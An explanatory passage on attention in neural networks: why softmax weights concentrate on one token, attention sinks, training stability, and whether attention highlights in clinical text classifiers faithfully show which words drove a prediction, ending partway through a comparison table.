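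In another experiment, they built a classification task with four labels and gave each label its own vocabulary, so any single token in a text was enough to identify the label. A model could have solved the task by spreading its weight evenly. They then took two texts with different labels and swapped their top-weighted tokens. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, this swap easily reversed the prediction, even though every other token still pointed to the original label. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. Highlighting the top token in the one-head model would correctly show where the model was sensitive, but a reader would be wrong to take that token as the only evidence in the text.

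### When one token really is the best

Three years earlier, *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) had shown that attention can also concentrate when the vectors in the weighted sum do not change. Its classifier scores each token by p · kᵢ, where p is a trained query vector and kᵢ is the token's key. In the main theorems, the rest of the model is fixed, so each token's usefulness for the correct label stays the same during training.

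If one token in a text is more useful than the others, any weight on another token makes the output slightly worse. Softmax can't give a weight of exactly zero, so there is always a little more to gain, and p keeps growing. Its length acts like an inverse temperature, since doubling p doubles every score gap. The theorems describe the direction in which p grows. If the selected token in each text has key k*, the direction is that of the shortest vector p for which

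p · (k* − kₜ) ≥ 1

holds for every other token t in every training text. A support vector machine, a classical method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin, solves the same kind of problem. Here the two groups are the selected tokens and all the rest.

Gradient descent doesn't always select the most useful token. From a suitable starting point, p converges to a direction that selects "locally optimal" tokens. Such a token only has to be more useful than the tokens for which the inequality above is an exact equality, so gradient descent can select it over a more useful token whose key lies elsewhere. For training on a single text, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that p converges to a direction that selects the most useful token from any starting point if all the other tokens are equally useful. They show that this result doesn't hold in general for several texts.

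They also trained an image transformer from scratch for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Early in training, its attention was spread almost at random over the 256 patches of each image. It gradually narrowed to a few salient patches while the attention weight matrices grew in size. The theory predicts both trends, but one training run can't rule out other causes.

The two theories explain concentration in different situations. The max-margin theory applies when some tokens really are more useful, so concentrating on them improves the output. In the value-softmax case, training can make any token useful but still ends up favouring one. A text classifier probably involves both, since its labels depend on particular words but its word vectors and encoder change during training. Tarzanagh and colleagues could treat joint training only indirectly, by analysing the best solutions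 available as the limit on weight size loosens. They left open how gradient descent itself behaves.

In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer text classifier whose word vectors are also trained. They prove that after a single gradient step, each word's vector has shifted towards the output direction in proportion to how much more often the word occurs under one label than under the other. If the query is then trained to the end and settles on a direction, that direction selects every word that occurs under only one label. The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one such word and that the other words have no statistical link to the label. Real reviews don't meet these assumptions, but models trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews showed a similar pattern, in which frequent words that go with one label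 got higher scores.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) extends the max-margin result to squared error in a minimal model that has to find and copy a matching token. The model's weights grow logarithmically with training time, and its attention ends up entirely on the match. Varre and colleagues, by contrast, found partial concentration with squared error. The copying task may also have solutions with finite weights, but under the theorem's assumptions gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights instead of converging to one of those solutions.

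Concentration helps when a single position in the sequence determines the answer. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) considers such a problem. Softmax attention can predict perfectly at any length, whereas the error of linear attention rises with length until it does no better than a model that ignores the input. A model that could never concentrate would struggle to find the one sentence in a long note that mentions a rash.

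### When the scores grow too fast

Score gaps can also grow so fast that they disrupt training. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked the entropy of attention during training for images, translation, speech and text. When the loss oscillated or diverged, entropy tended to drop sharply at the same time. They called this drop entropy collapse. Doubling the learning rate of one well-tuned image transformer drove the entropy of all its attention to near zero and made training diverge.

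To test whether low entropy causes unstable training or only accompanies it, the researchers cut the softmax temperature to a tenth partway through training an image model, which multiplied every score gap by ten. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, this pushed the entropy to near zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it finished with lower accuracy than a model trained without the change. Very peaked attention can therefore destabilise training, particularly early on, but it doesn't always do so.

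Their theorem gives the lowest entropy that attention can have for a given size of the weight matrices and the inputs. This minimum is the entropy of the case described earlier, in which one token has the highest score and many others tie below it, with a score gap set by those sizes. The other tokens' share of the attention shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, so moderate growth in the weight matrices can remove most of the entropy. Their remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most it can stretch a vector) and multiplies the result by one learned number, so the size of the matrix changes slowly and smoothly. In a test of eight combinations of settings, training diverged in seven with the standard recipe and converged in all eight with σReparam.

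Large language models now mostly use a related method, QK-Norm, which *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes as widely adopted. It rescales every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. *IMU-1* (2026), which reports on the training of small language models, uses the version

score = g × (q / RMS(q)) · (k / RMS(k))

where RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries and g is a learned number. This puts a ceiling on the scores, but a high one. With g = 1 and 128 entries per vector, scores can range from −128 to 128, which leaves room for one token to take practically all the weight. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) shows the largest score under such a scheme rising early in training and then levelling off. QK-Clip instead scales a head's weights down whenever its largest score passes a threshold, and *QuacK*, the method in *Controlling changes to attention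 logits* (2025), limits how fast the scores change. The purpose of all these methods is stable training, and none of them aims at highlights that are easier to interpret.

Clipping can also alter heads that have very large scores by design. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of up to about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and usable language model. Between 26 and 28 of its heads exceeded 100, a common threshold for clipping, and all of these were attention-sink heads.

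### Somewhere for the weight to go

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a great deal of attention from many positions regardless of its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token gets the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models. BERT has sinks too. Its early heads often attend to the marker at the start of the text, its middle heads to the marker that separates segments, and its deep heads to full stops.

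These tokens, called attention sinks, carry almost no information about the text. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the first token gets little attention in the initial layers, then suddenly gets a lot around layer 2, where its vector also becomes much longer.

The usual explanation is that concentrating attention on one token lets a head add almost nothing when it has no useful output. A transformer keeps a running vector at each position, and each head adds a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors to it. Many heads are specialised and have nothing useful to add at most positions. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces an example from the language model Gemma 7B, a head that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.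 When inactive, the head can't give every token a weight of zero, because softmax weights sum to 1. But if one token's value vector is close to zero, the head can put all its weight on that token and add almost nothing.

In principle, the vectors of several tokens could also cancel each other out, but that would be hard to arrange for every possible text because only the start marker stays the same from one text to the next.

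### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo proved a version of this explanation for a specific task. One token in each sequence is a trigger, where the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. At every other position, it must output zero. He proved that as the worst-case error of a model with one softmax attention layer goes to zero, the attention weight on the start marker goes to 1 at all positions without a trigger, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

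The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model put a noticeable share of its weight on ordinary tokens at a position where the output must be zero. Then the value vectors of those tokens would have to be nearly zero. Ran-Milo uses very short sequences to rule out that they merely cancel. The model computes value vectors the same way everywhere, so they would still be nearly zero at the trigger, where the output must reflect the tokens' content. Two sequences that differ only in one such token require different outputs at the trigger, and the model couldn't produce them.

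ReLU attention avoids this problem because its weights don't have to add up to a fixed total. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on the start marker. His experiments used sequences of 16 tokens. Over 1,000 test sequences with the trigger in position 8, the trained softmax model put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every position without a trigger. The ReLU model put almost none there and did the task about as well. Softmax and ReLU models with two and four layers differed in the same way. For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position, and one head in a four-layer softmax model had no sink.

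Ran-Milo argues that sinks are necessary for his task, whatever the training method, while Varre and colleagues treat them as a by-product of training. These results are compatible, because softmax attention can't do some tasks without a sink, and softmax training also produces peaked weights where the task doesn't need them. How much each contributes to the concentration in a large language model is unknown. In a small experiment, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*) removed almost all of the sink from a model of about a million parameters by changing only the training objective, which suggests that the task is important.

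In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) question an assumption behind this kind of necessity proof, which is that any pair of tokens that can occur somewhere in a text can also occur right after the start marker. They replace it with milder conditions, which they checked in trained language models, and show that under these conditions a head outputs zero exactly when it has a sink. They also ask why a head should output zero at all, since a position could also keep out information from other tokens by attending only to itself. Trained models do contain heads that work this way, but sinks are more common. The researchers attribute this to weight size, because a sink requires smaller weights in a wide range of settings and training usually penalises large ones.

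Concentrating attention on a few tokens also helps keep the vectors at different positions distinct. When attention spreads evenly, every position receives a similar mixture, so the vectors become more alike. In most heads of the language models measured, more uniform attention did make the vectors more similar.

### One pattern, two jobs

An attention sink appears as a vertical stripe on a map of attention weights, because many positions attend to the same token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that two different computations produce this stripe. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In the other, which the paper calls broadcast, the sink's value vector has a normal length and the head adds the same information to every position.

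They separated do-nothing sinks from broadcast sinks in image transformers by looking at the value vectors, which the attention weights multiply. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of normal length, and their heads added nearly the same vector at every position, up to a scaling factor. Interventions supported the distinction, since setting the value vector to zero made little difference for do-nothing sinks, as expected, while removing a broadcast sink's contribution changed the model's final representations.

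These are image models, and the proportions in text models may differ. But the same reasoning applies to any softmax head, so weights alone can't show whether the top token carried information or contributed little. The earlier finding that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B gets a lot of attention but contributes little fits the do-nothing kind.

### What a sink does to a highlight

If a highlight shows raw weights from a head with a sink, the darkest token may be the start marker, a separator or a full stop. Developers could delete such tokens and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This keeps the ratios between those weights but removes the evidence that the head was mostly idle. The result also depends on when the rescaling happens.

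In an example with invented weights for the note about a rash, an idle head puts 0.98 on the start marker, 0.015 on "began" and 0.005 on "drugs". An active head puts 0.10 on the marker, 0.72 on "drugs" and 0.18 on "rash".

| Word | Average the heads, then delete the marker and rescale | Delete the marker and rescale in each head, then average |
|---|---|---|
| drugs | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| rash | 0.20 | 0.10 |
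| began | 0.02 | 0.38 |

In the last column, "began" is the second most prominent word, although no head gave it more than 1.5% of its weight. Rescaling made an idle head's small remaining weights look like a strong preference. Averaging the heads before rescaling avoids this, because an idle head then contributes little weight. Neither order helps with a broadcast sink, because deleting it discards information that the model used.

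A sink is also harder to delete when it is an ordinary word. Su and colleagues list start markers, strong delimiters and tokens with little meaning among the sinks of language models. A filter that removes only special markers would leave the words with little meaning highlighted.

The theorem about triggers doesn't apply directly to the classifier with a single attention layer, because that classifier has no running vector that attention could leave unchanged. But it has a similar difficulty with notes that contain no sign of a drug reaction. The weights still have to sum to 1, so training may well lead the classifier to put them on some common token whose encoder state produces the answer "no reaction". A reader who saw that token highlighted could easily mistake it for evidence, when the classifier was only using it as a default.

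### Gates and extra terms

Newer architectures give a head other ways to add little to the output. Gated attention multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input. When these numbers are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. The main result comes from Qiu and colleagues (2025), cited by Rizwan and colleagues. In a language model with 15 billion parameters and without gating, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. Giving each head its own gate reduced the average to 4.8%, while a single gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1%.

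Kimi K3, a recent language model with a million-token context window, uses such gates in its full-attention layers. But Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the drop in their own million-parameter models, so the effect may depend on scale. Fesser and colleagues found that gating in image transformers removed the do-nothing sinks but increased the broadcast ones. A gate gives the head another way to add nothing, but not another way to share information.

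Another remedy changes the softmax itself. The survey by Su and colleagues includes modified softmax functions and learnable attention biases. In a simple version, the denominator gets an extra term that belongs to no token:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(eⱼ))

where b is a learned number. The weights of the real tokens then sum to less than 1, and the missing part plays the role of the sink. In the example sentence from the beginning, whose scores are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 4, setting b = 7 would reduce the weight on "drugs" from 0.82 to 0.05 and the total over all five tokens to 0.06. Functions that allow a total of zero go further, but they have problems of their own. *Softpick* is one of these, and according to *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) it needs no sink and comes close to softmax in small models, then falls behind in larger ones.

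These changes make weights easier to interpret only if the display accounts for them. With the extra term, a highlight scaled to the largest weight would still show a dark "drugs" on a pale background, even if the head had assigned 94% of its weight to no token. With a gate, the weights still sum to 1, so a head whose gate is almost closed can show a sharp peak that has almost no effect on the output. To let readers distinguish a head that relied on "drugs" from one that contributed almost nothing, a developer would need to multiply the weights by the gate or show the unused share next to the text.

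## Why do generic words such as "age" or "drugs" get the highlight?

Suppose a classifier reads hospital notes and predicts whether a patient will stay longer than usual. In the note "age 84 with chronic kidney disease", the highlight darkens "age" and leaves "84" and "kidney disease" almost white. A doctor can learn from the highlight only that the note mentions age.

This example is constructed, but some published highlights resemble it. In *Progress Notes Classification and Keyword Extraction using Attention-based Deep Learning Models*, the top words for one note were "female", "injection", "knee" and what looks like a first name. For another, they included "patient" as well as "respiratory" and "bipap", a form of breathing support. The highlight also depends on whether single words or phrases are ranked. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, which grades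 patients' fitness before surgery, ranks phrases, and its highlight for one patient includes the actual age, "72-year-old".

"Age" could be highlighted for at least four reasons. The word may score highly in every note because it is correlated with one label across the training data. The encoder state at "age" may contain information from "84". The large weight may multiply a vector that adds little to the output. Or the word "age" may be enough to predict the label, in which case the highlight is faithful but uninformative.

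### One score for each word type

*Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) shows how training changes the scores in a classifier with one attention layer. The main analysis leaves out the encoder, so attention applies directly to the word vectors. Each word type (an entry in the vocabulary, such as "age") then has the same score in every document, but its weight varies with the other words present.

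A word with vector x has two numbers:

attention score = x · v / T

polarity score p = x · w

Here v is the query vector that all documents share, and w is the final layer's vector. T, which Sun and Lu call the scaling factor, has the same role as the temperature. A word's polarity score measures how strongly the word points towards the positive label (above zero) or the negative label (below zero). The document's score s is the attention-weighted average of these polarity scores, and its sign decides the label.

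Let y be +1 for a document with the positive label and −1 for one with the negative label. Let γ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, and α the word's attention weight. Each occurrence of the word then pushes its attention score up or down in proportion to

y γ α (p − s)

This is the competition from the value-softmax model, extended to two labels. A word's score rises if the word points towards the right label more strongly than the document's average. For a word found mainly in positive documents, p is above s and y is +1; for one found mainly in negative documents, p is below s and y is −1. The score rises in both cases. A neutral word has a p near zero. Sun and Lu treat the total push on its score as roughly zero, though each push is slightly negative in correctly classified documents. Either way, the scores of words associated with a label rise relative to those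 of neutral words.

Because every occurrence of a word type uses the same vector, the pushes add up. Write R for the sum of y γ α (p − s) over all occurrences of the word in m training documents, and P for the sum of y γ α over the same occurrences. The attention score then changes at the rate

(1/m) × [ ‖v‖² R / T² + (v · w) P / T + (1/T²) Σⱼ y γ αⱼ (pⱼ − s)(x · xⱼ) ]

The R term is the push just described. The last term comes from changes to the query, which moves towards the vectors of useful words anywhere in the training data, so a word's score also rises if its vector resembles theirs. The P term can distort the scores. P is positive for positive words and negative for negative ones, so this term raises the scores of one group and lowers those of the other unless v and w are perpendicular. The P term shrinks more slowly than the other two as T grows, so it dominates when T is large.

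Sun and Lu checked this on film reviews and newsgroup posts, with 100-dimensional word vectors trained from scratch. At T = 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. At T = 100, the positive words in one set of film reviews scored below the neutral ones. Accuracy on those reviews was still 81.2%, compared with 82.2% at T = 10, because the attention weights were nearly equal and the model could rely on the average polarity score. At T = 0.001, accuracy fell to 55.3%, not much better than guessing.

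This theory can explain why "age" is dark if the word itself is more common in notes about long stays, perhaps because the notes of older patients state it more often. It also suggests why "84" stays pale. Suppose "age" occurs 400 times in notes about long stays and 100 times in the others, while "84" occurs 5 times in the first group and once in the second. The two words are about equally predictive, but the vector for "age" gets 500 pushes and the vector for "84" gets 6. The model also has to learn "83" and "85" separately. Del Gaizo, Sherard and colleagues point out in *Prediction of coronary artery bypass graft outcomes using a single surgical note* (2024) that a model that treats numbers as words has separate tokens for 1.7 and 1.8, and a small dataset may have few or no examples of either. For a model that predicts death or serious complications after heart surgery, they replaced most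 numbers with a general tag and encoded two kinds of blood-test result by their size and context. The mean AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk) rose from 0.788 to 0.821.

The theory predicts low scores for words that are equally common under both labels, as "patient" probably is in most medical datasets. Such words can still get the highlight if the other words in the text score even lower. In the three-word review "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the highest.

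### The state at "age" also holds "84"

Most classifiers have an encoder, so a word's score can change with its context, and the vector at "age" can carry information from "84". Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the encoder states within a text become. They used LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on 14 sets of texts. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states:

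conicity = (1/n) Σ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point the same way. For n perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is 1/√n, or about 0.24 for 18 tokens and 0.02 for 2,000, so the same conicity is more striking in a long text. Across the 14 sets it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, while for vectors pointing in random directions it ranged from 0.02 to 0.30.

If the hidden states are nearly parallel and similar in length, their weighted average barely depends on the weights. The model can put its weight on "age", "84" or a comma and get much the same answer. Punctuation is a useful check because it has little content of its own. In Yelp restaurant reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. The figures were 10.5% and 34.0% in Amazon reviews, and 11.6% and 23.0% in pairs of questions from the website Quora.

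Besides carrying information from neighbouring words, punctuation may be informative itself. An exclamation mark may go with enthusiastic reviews, for example. To test their explanation, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a "diversity LSTM", which has the same architecture but an extra penalty on conicity during training. The share of attention on punctuation fell to 3.1% for Yelp, 13.8% for Amazon and 3.4% for Quora. Accuracy on Yelp fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so putting so much weight on punctuation was evidently unnecessary there.

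| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary LSTM | Conicity, random directions | Conicity, diversity LSTM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 88.5% | 90.1% |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 92.0% |
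| Questions on news articles | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 63.1% | 58.2% |

Accuracy changed little on most tasks but fell by about five points on questions about news articles. A stricter design, the orthogonal LSTM, subtracts from each state its component along the mean of the previous states. It did about as well on many datasets but lost five points on the diabetes notes.

The diversity LSTM also gave more attention to words that mattered for the prediction. For each text, a second network selected a small set of words that was enough for an accurate prediction. The share of attention on these words rose from 28% to 76% in the tweets about drug reactions, and from 61% to 74% in the anaemia notes. Part of this increase may come from the diversity LSTM's larger sets on both datasets (31% of the words instead of 23% in the tweets).

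People also preferred the new highlights. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two models' heatmaps on 200 examples from each of four datasets, with three people judging each example. By majority vote, they considered the diversity LSTM's heatmap the better explanation for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews, 88.4% of the Quora pairs, 62.2% of the examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 99.0% of a set of simple artificial questions. For Yelp, they preferred it more often for leaving out unnecessary words (89.5%) than for including all the necessary ones (64.9%). These are judgements of plausibility, and the study included no medical notes or clinicians.

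### How much each state gives away

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, looked at what each encoder state would predict on its own. Since the attention weights sum to 1, a linear final layer can be applied to the states before averaging instead of after:

output = Σ αᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

where b is a constant. Each term in brackets is the output the model would give if that token had all the weight. In an ordinary LSTM classifier, most words in an example film review, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the whole review. If "age", "84", "with" and "disease" would each predict a long stay with a probability of 90%, then any set of weights over them gives 90%, and the colours can't show which word supplied the evidence.

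Tutek and Šnajder think this happens because the training task gives the model no reason to keep each state close to its own word. They tried several remedies:

- adding the word's vector to its state, or attaching it at the end;
- penalising the squared distance between the state and the word's vector, which they call tying;
- hiding 15% of the words at random and training the model to predict them as well as the label.

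In film reviews, the average probability that single states gave for the predicted label fell from 0.71 to 0.59 with tying, where 0.5 is undecided. The anaemia classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. The datasets had no human markings of the relevant words, so the experiment doesn't show that the highlights moved to better words.

Mixing seems to become more of a problem with depth. In a preliminary test on newsgroup posts, replacing the trained attention weights with equal ones lowered F1 by 9.8 points in a one-layer LSTM but did not lower it in a three-layer LSTM. Patel, Konam and Selvaraj (2020) had a related problem in *Weakly Supervised Medication Regimen Extraction from Medical Conversations*, where they used attention to find phrases such as "one tablet once a month" in conversations between doctors and patients. They had to keep the encoder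 (BERT) fixed, because training it spread each token's information to nearby tokens and made the extracted phrases much worse. Even with a fixed encoder, softmax attention found the right part of the conversation but gave very low weights to some words inside the phrase, which is close to what happens when "age" is dark and "84" is pale.

Mixing doesn't by itself make attention narrow. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (2021) reports that an attention layer on top of a transformer spread its weight over the whole sentence, and gives the same explanation, that the lower layers had distributed the information across all the tokens. When every state holds the answer, the task doesn't favour any position, so the weights can stay broad or settle on one word for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as a slightly higher weight early in training.

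A different remedy brings back a score for each word type. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each weighted state by a learned number that depends only on the word, not on its context:

c = Σ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

In the simplest version, sᵢ is the sum of the entries of the word's vector, multiplied by a number trained for each vocabulary entry. The researchers then removed words in order of importance until the prediction changed. On the anaemia notes, which average about 2,200 words, the prediction changed after they removed 44 words instead of 220.

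That improvement came from ranking words by attention weight times gradient. When words were ranked by raw weight, as in most highlights, the new method made the top word a worse guide to the model's predictions on four of the five datasets. On the anaemia notes, removing that word changed 2.5% of predictions with the new method and 3.0% without it. Longer lists of top words ranked by raw weight improved only modestly, on four datasets. The weaker results with raw weights are understandable, because the model now multiplies each state by αᵢsᵢ, and a display of αᵢ alone leaves out sᵢ.

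### Large weights on short vectors

Even without the extra factor sᵢ, a large attention weight can multiply a vector that adds little. The figures below are invented for the constructed note, with the polarity score taken from the encoder state at each word.

| Word | Attention weight | Polarity score | Contribution (weight × polarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 84 | 0.07 | 3.0 | 0.21 |
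| with | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| chronic | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| kidney | 0.06 | 4.0 | 0.24 |
| disease | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

"Age" has 80% of the weight but supplies only 14% of the 0.59 total. A highlight based on contributions would put most of the colour on "kidney" and "84".

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this kind of cancellation in BERT. A BERT head transforms the vector x at each token into a new vector f(x), multiplies it by the attention weight α, and adds up the results. They measured the length of the product, ‖α f(x)‖, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's attention sinks (the opening marker, the separator and full stops) and commas seemed very important when judged by weight alone, but their contributions were generally small when judged by the length of the product. For the separator, the rank correlation between a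 token's weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go to shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

The result for word frequency is more relevant to "age". Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and compared the ranks with each word's average weight and average vector length. The correlation was 0.75 for length and 0.06 for weight. Without the special markers, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. BERT reduces the influence of common words mainly by giving them short vectors, and a display of the weights doesn't show most of this effect. "Age" and "patient" are common in hospital notes, so a medical model could treat them the same way, but these measurements come from a general-purpose BERT not trained to classify notes.

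In a simpler model, a generic word got a much larger attention weight than an informative one but contributed less to the prediction. *Attention Word Embedding* (Sonkar, Waters and Baraniuk, 2020) trained a model to guess a hidden word from the words around it, using attention weights that don't have to sum to 1. When the hidden word was "child" in "mother and child crossing the road", the weight on "and" was 746 and the weight on "mother" was 2.5. Each word's contribution to the guess is its weight times the similarity between its vector and the hidden word's vector. The similarity for "and" was zero to three decimal places, so its contribution was below 0.4, while "mother" contributed 2.7.

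A generic word can affect the prediction if its weight is large enough, even when its vector is nearly irrelevant. Sonkar and colleagues conclude that common words have no effect despite their large weights, but one of their own examples doesn't fit. In "professor scolded students for playing games", with "playing" hidden, "for" had a weight of 2,190 and a similarity of 0.001. Their product is about 2.2, roughly the same as for "games", although rounding means the true value could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.3. It's therefore safer to calculate the product than to assume that a generic word has no effect.

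### When the generic word is enough

A highlight on "age" could also accurately show what the classifier relies on. If most training notes with the word "age" came from a geriatric ward where patients stay longer, the classifier could do well without using the patient's actual age. If nearly every note that mentions "drugs" reports a drug reaction, it wouldn't need the drug's name.

Labels are often much coarser than the text, which makes generic words more likely to get the highlight. Patel and colleagues give the example "you take one pill on Monday and one on Thursday", said about the medicine Fosamax. The labels for this passage are "twice a week" for frequency and "pill" for route. A classifier that predicts the route needs only the word "pill", so highlighting that word would be a correct explanation. The highlight wouldn't help a patient who wants to know which medicine to take on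 which day, because the route label doesn't depend on the medicine's name or the day.

The diabetes notes in Tutek and Šnajder's experiments are an extreme case of reliance on a few words. Every change they made to the attention weights reduced the F1 score to zero, because a very small number of tokens identify the positive notes with high precision. The weights clearly mattered here, even though Mohankumar and colleagues measured a higher conicity for diabetes notes (0.61) than for Yelp reviews (0.53). Conicity isn't a complete guide because an average over about 1,700 tokens can be high even if a few decisive states differ from the rest.

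*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) describes models that read a trial report and predict whether a treatment had an effect. Even after training that aimed their attention at the evidence, less than 14% of the attention weight fell on the words that annotators had marked as evidence. That could still be more than an even spread of attention would give them, since the marked passages may be a small part of each report. But the models scored over 20 points lower than a version that received the evidence directly, which suggests that the other words they highlighted were a poor substitute.

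### A control without attention

If attention alone caused the generic highlights, LIME should avoid them, because it ignores attention weights. It deletes random sets of words from a text, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple linear formula that gives each word an importance score. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to a transformer that predicts whether patients with kidney stones will stay in hospital longer than the median. The data consisted of 467 discharge summaries.

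One study collected LIME's ten most important tokens for each of 20 summaries. The most frequent tokens on these lists included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". Words like "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" dominated only after such tokens were filtered out. Generic words can therefore rank highest even in explanations that don't use attention weights. However, the count favours words that occur in almost every summary, since "and" could appear on all 20 lists, while the name of a rare procedure may only be able to appear on one.

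The model may have used some of these tokens. Removing the top one or two usually made its confidence drop sharply, while removing random tokens had a weaker effect. Underscores could be informative, because they replace names and dates in these records, and a longer stay may leave more dates to remove. But Miok and colleagues don't report which tokens caused the sharp drops, so "pain" may have caused them more often than "and".

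LIME is also imperfect because it bases its importance scores on the model's reactions to notes with words removed, which differ greatly from the notes used in training. In a test on an invented note about a patient with chest pain, 86 of the 500 versions with missing words still got a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. One that scored 0.778 had lost most of its grammar and several of its diagnoses. The LIME control makes it unlikely that softmax is the only cause of generic highlights, but it can't separate what the model relies on from what LIME adds.

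### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when someone changes the constructed note or the way of reading the model.

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "Age" has a high score everywhere | Put "age" into many unrelated notes and record its score before softmax | The score stays high whatever the context |
| The state at "age" holds "84" | Change "84" to "24" and compute the prediction from the state at "age" alone | That prediction changes |
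| The vector at "age" adds little | Multiply each weight by the polarity score of its state | "Age" drops down the ranking |
| "Age" is enough for the label | Keep "age" but replace the number and the condition with neutral words | The prediction stays the same |

The score before softmax matters in the first test because the weight on "age" also depends on the other tokens' scores. The last test needs a second test that replaces "age" itself, because a prediction that stays the same after every change may be the model's default answer.

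A generic highlight can have more than one cause. A word that often appears with a label in the training data will often have a high score and also be enough for the prediction. If changing "84" to "24" changes the prediction made from the state at "age", the model is collecting information at "age", and the evidence came at least partly from the number. None of the studies above ran all four tests on one medical classifier, so it's unknown how often each cause applies.

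The right remedy also depends on the cause. *Collaborative Graph Learning with Auxiliary Text for Temporal Event Prediction in Healthcare* (2021) penalises attention weights that depart from TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in the others, so that words such as "patient" and "doctor" get little highlight. In the constructed note, this would probably move the highlight from "age" to "84". If the classifier was already using the number, which the encoder had moved to the state at "age", the new highlight would be more faithful. But if the word "age" decided the prediction, the classifier could still use it through the state at "84", which also contains information from its neighbour, and the highlight would be less faithful even though it looked more sensible.

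## Does a peaked highlight show which words decided the prediction?

A peaked highlight doesn't reliably show which words decided the prediction. In classifiers with a recurrent encoder, researchers have often moved the peak to other words, or removed the top-weighted item, without changing the prediction. But the peak tends to matter when a few specific words determine the answer, and trained weights usually favour words that are informative on their own. Much of the dispute comes from tests that measure different things, and some of the best-known results depend very little on the top one or two words.

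### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace started the dispute by comparing attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, and the other, called leave-one-out, was how much the output changed when they deleted the word. Their models classified film reviews, tweets, news and hospital notes, answered questions about texts, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

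They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

| Texts | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, simple encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
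|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
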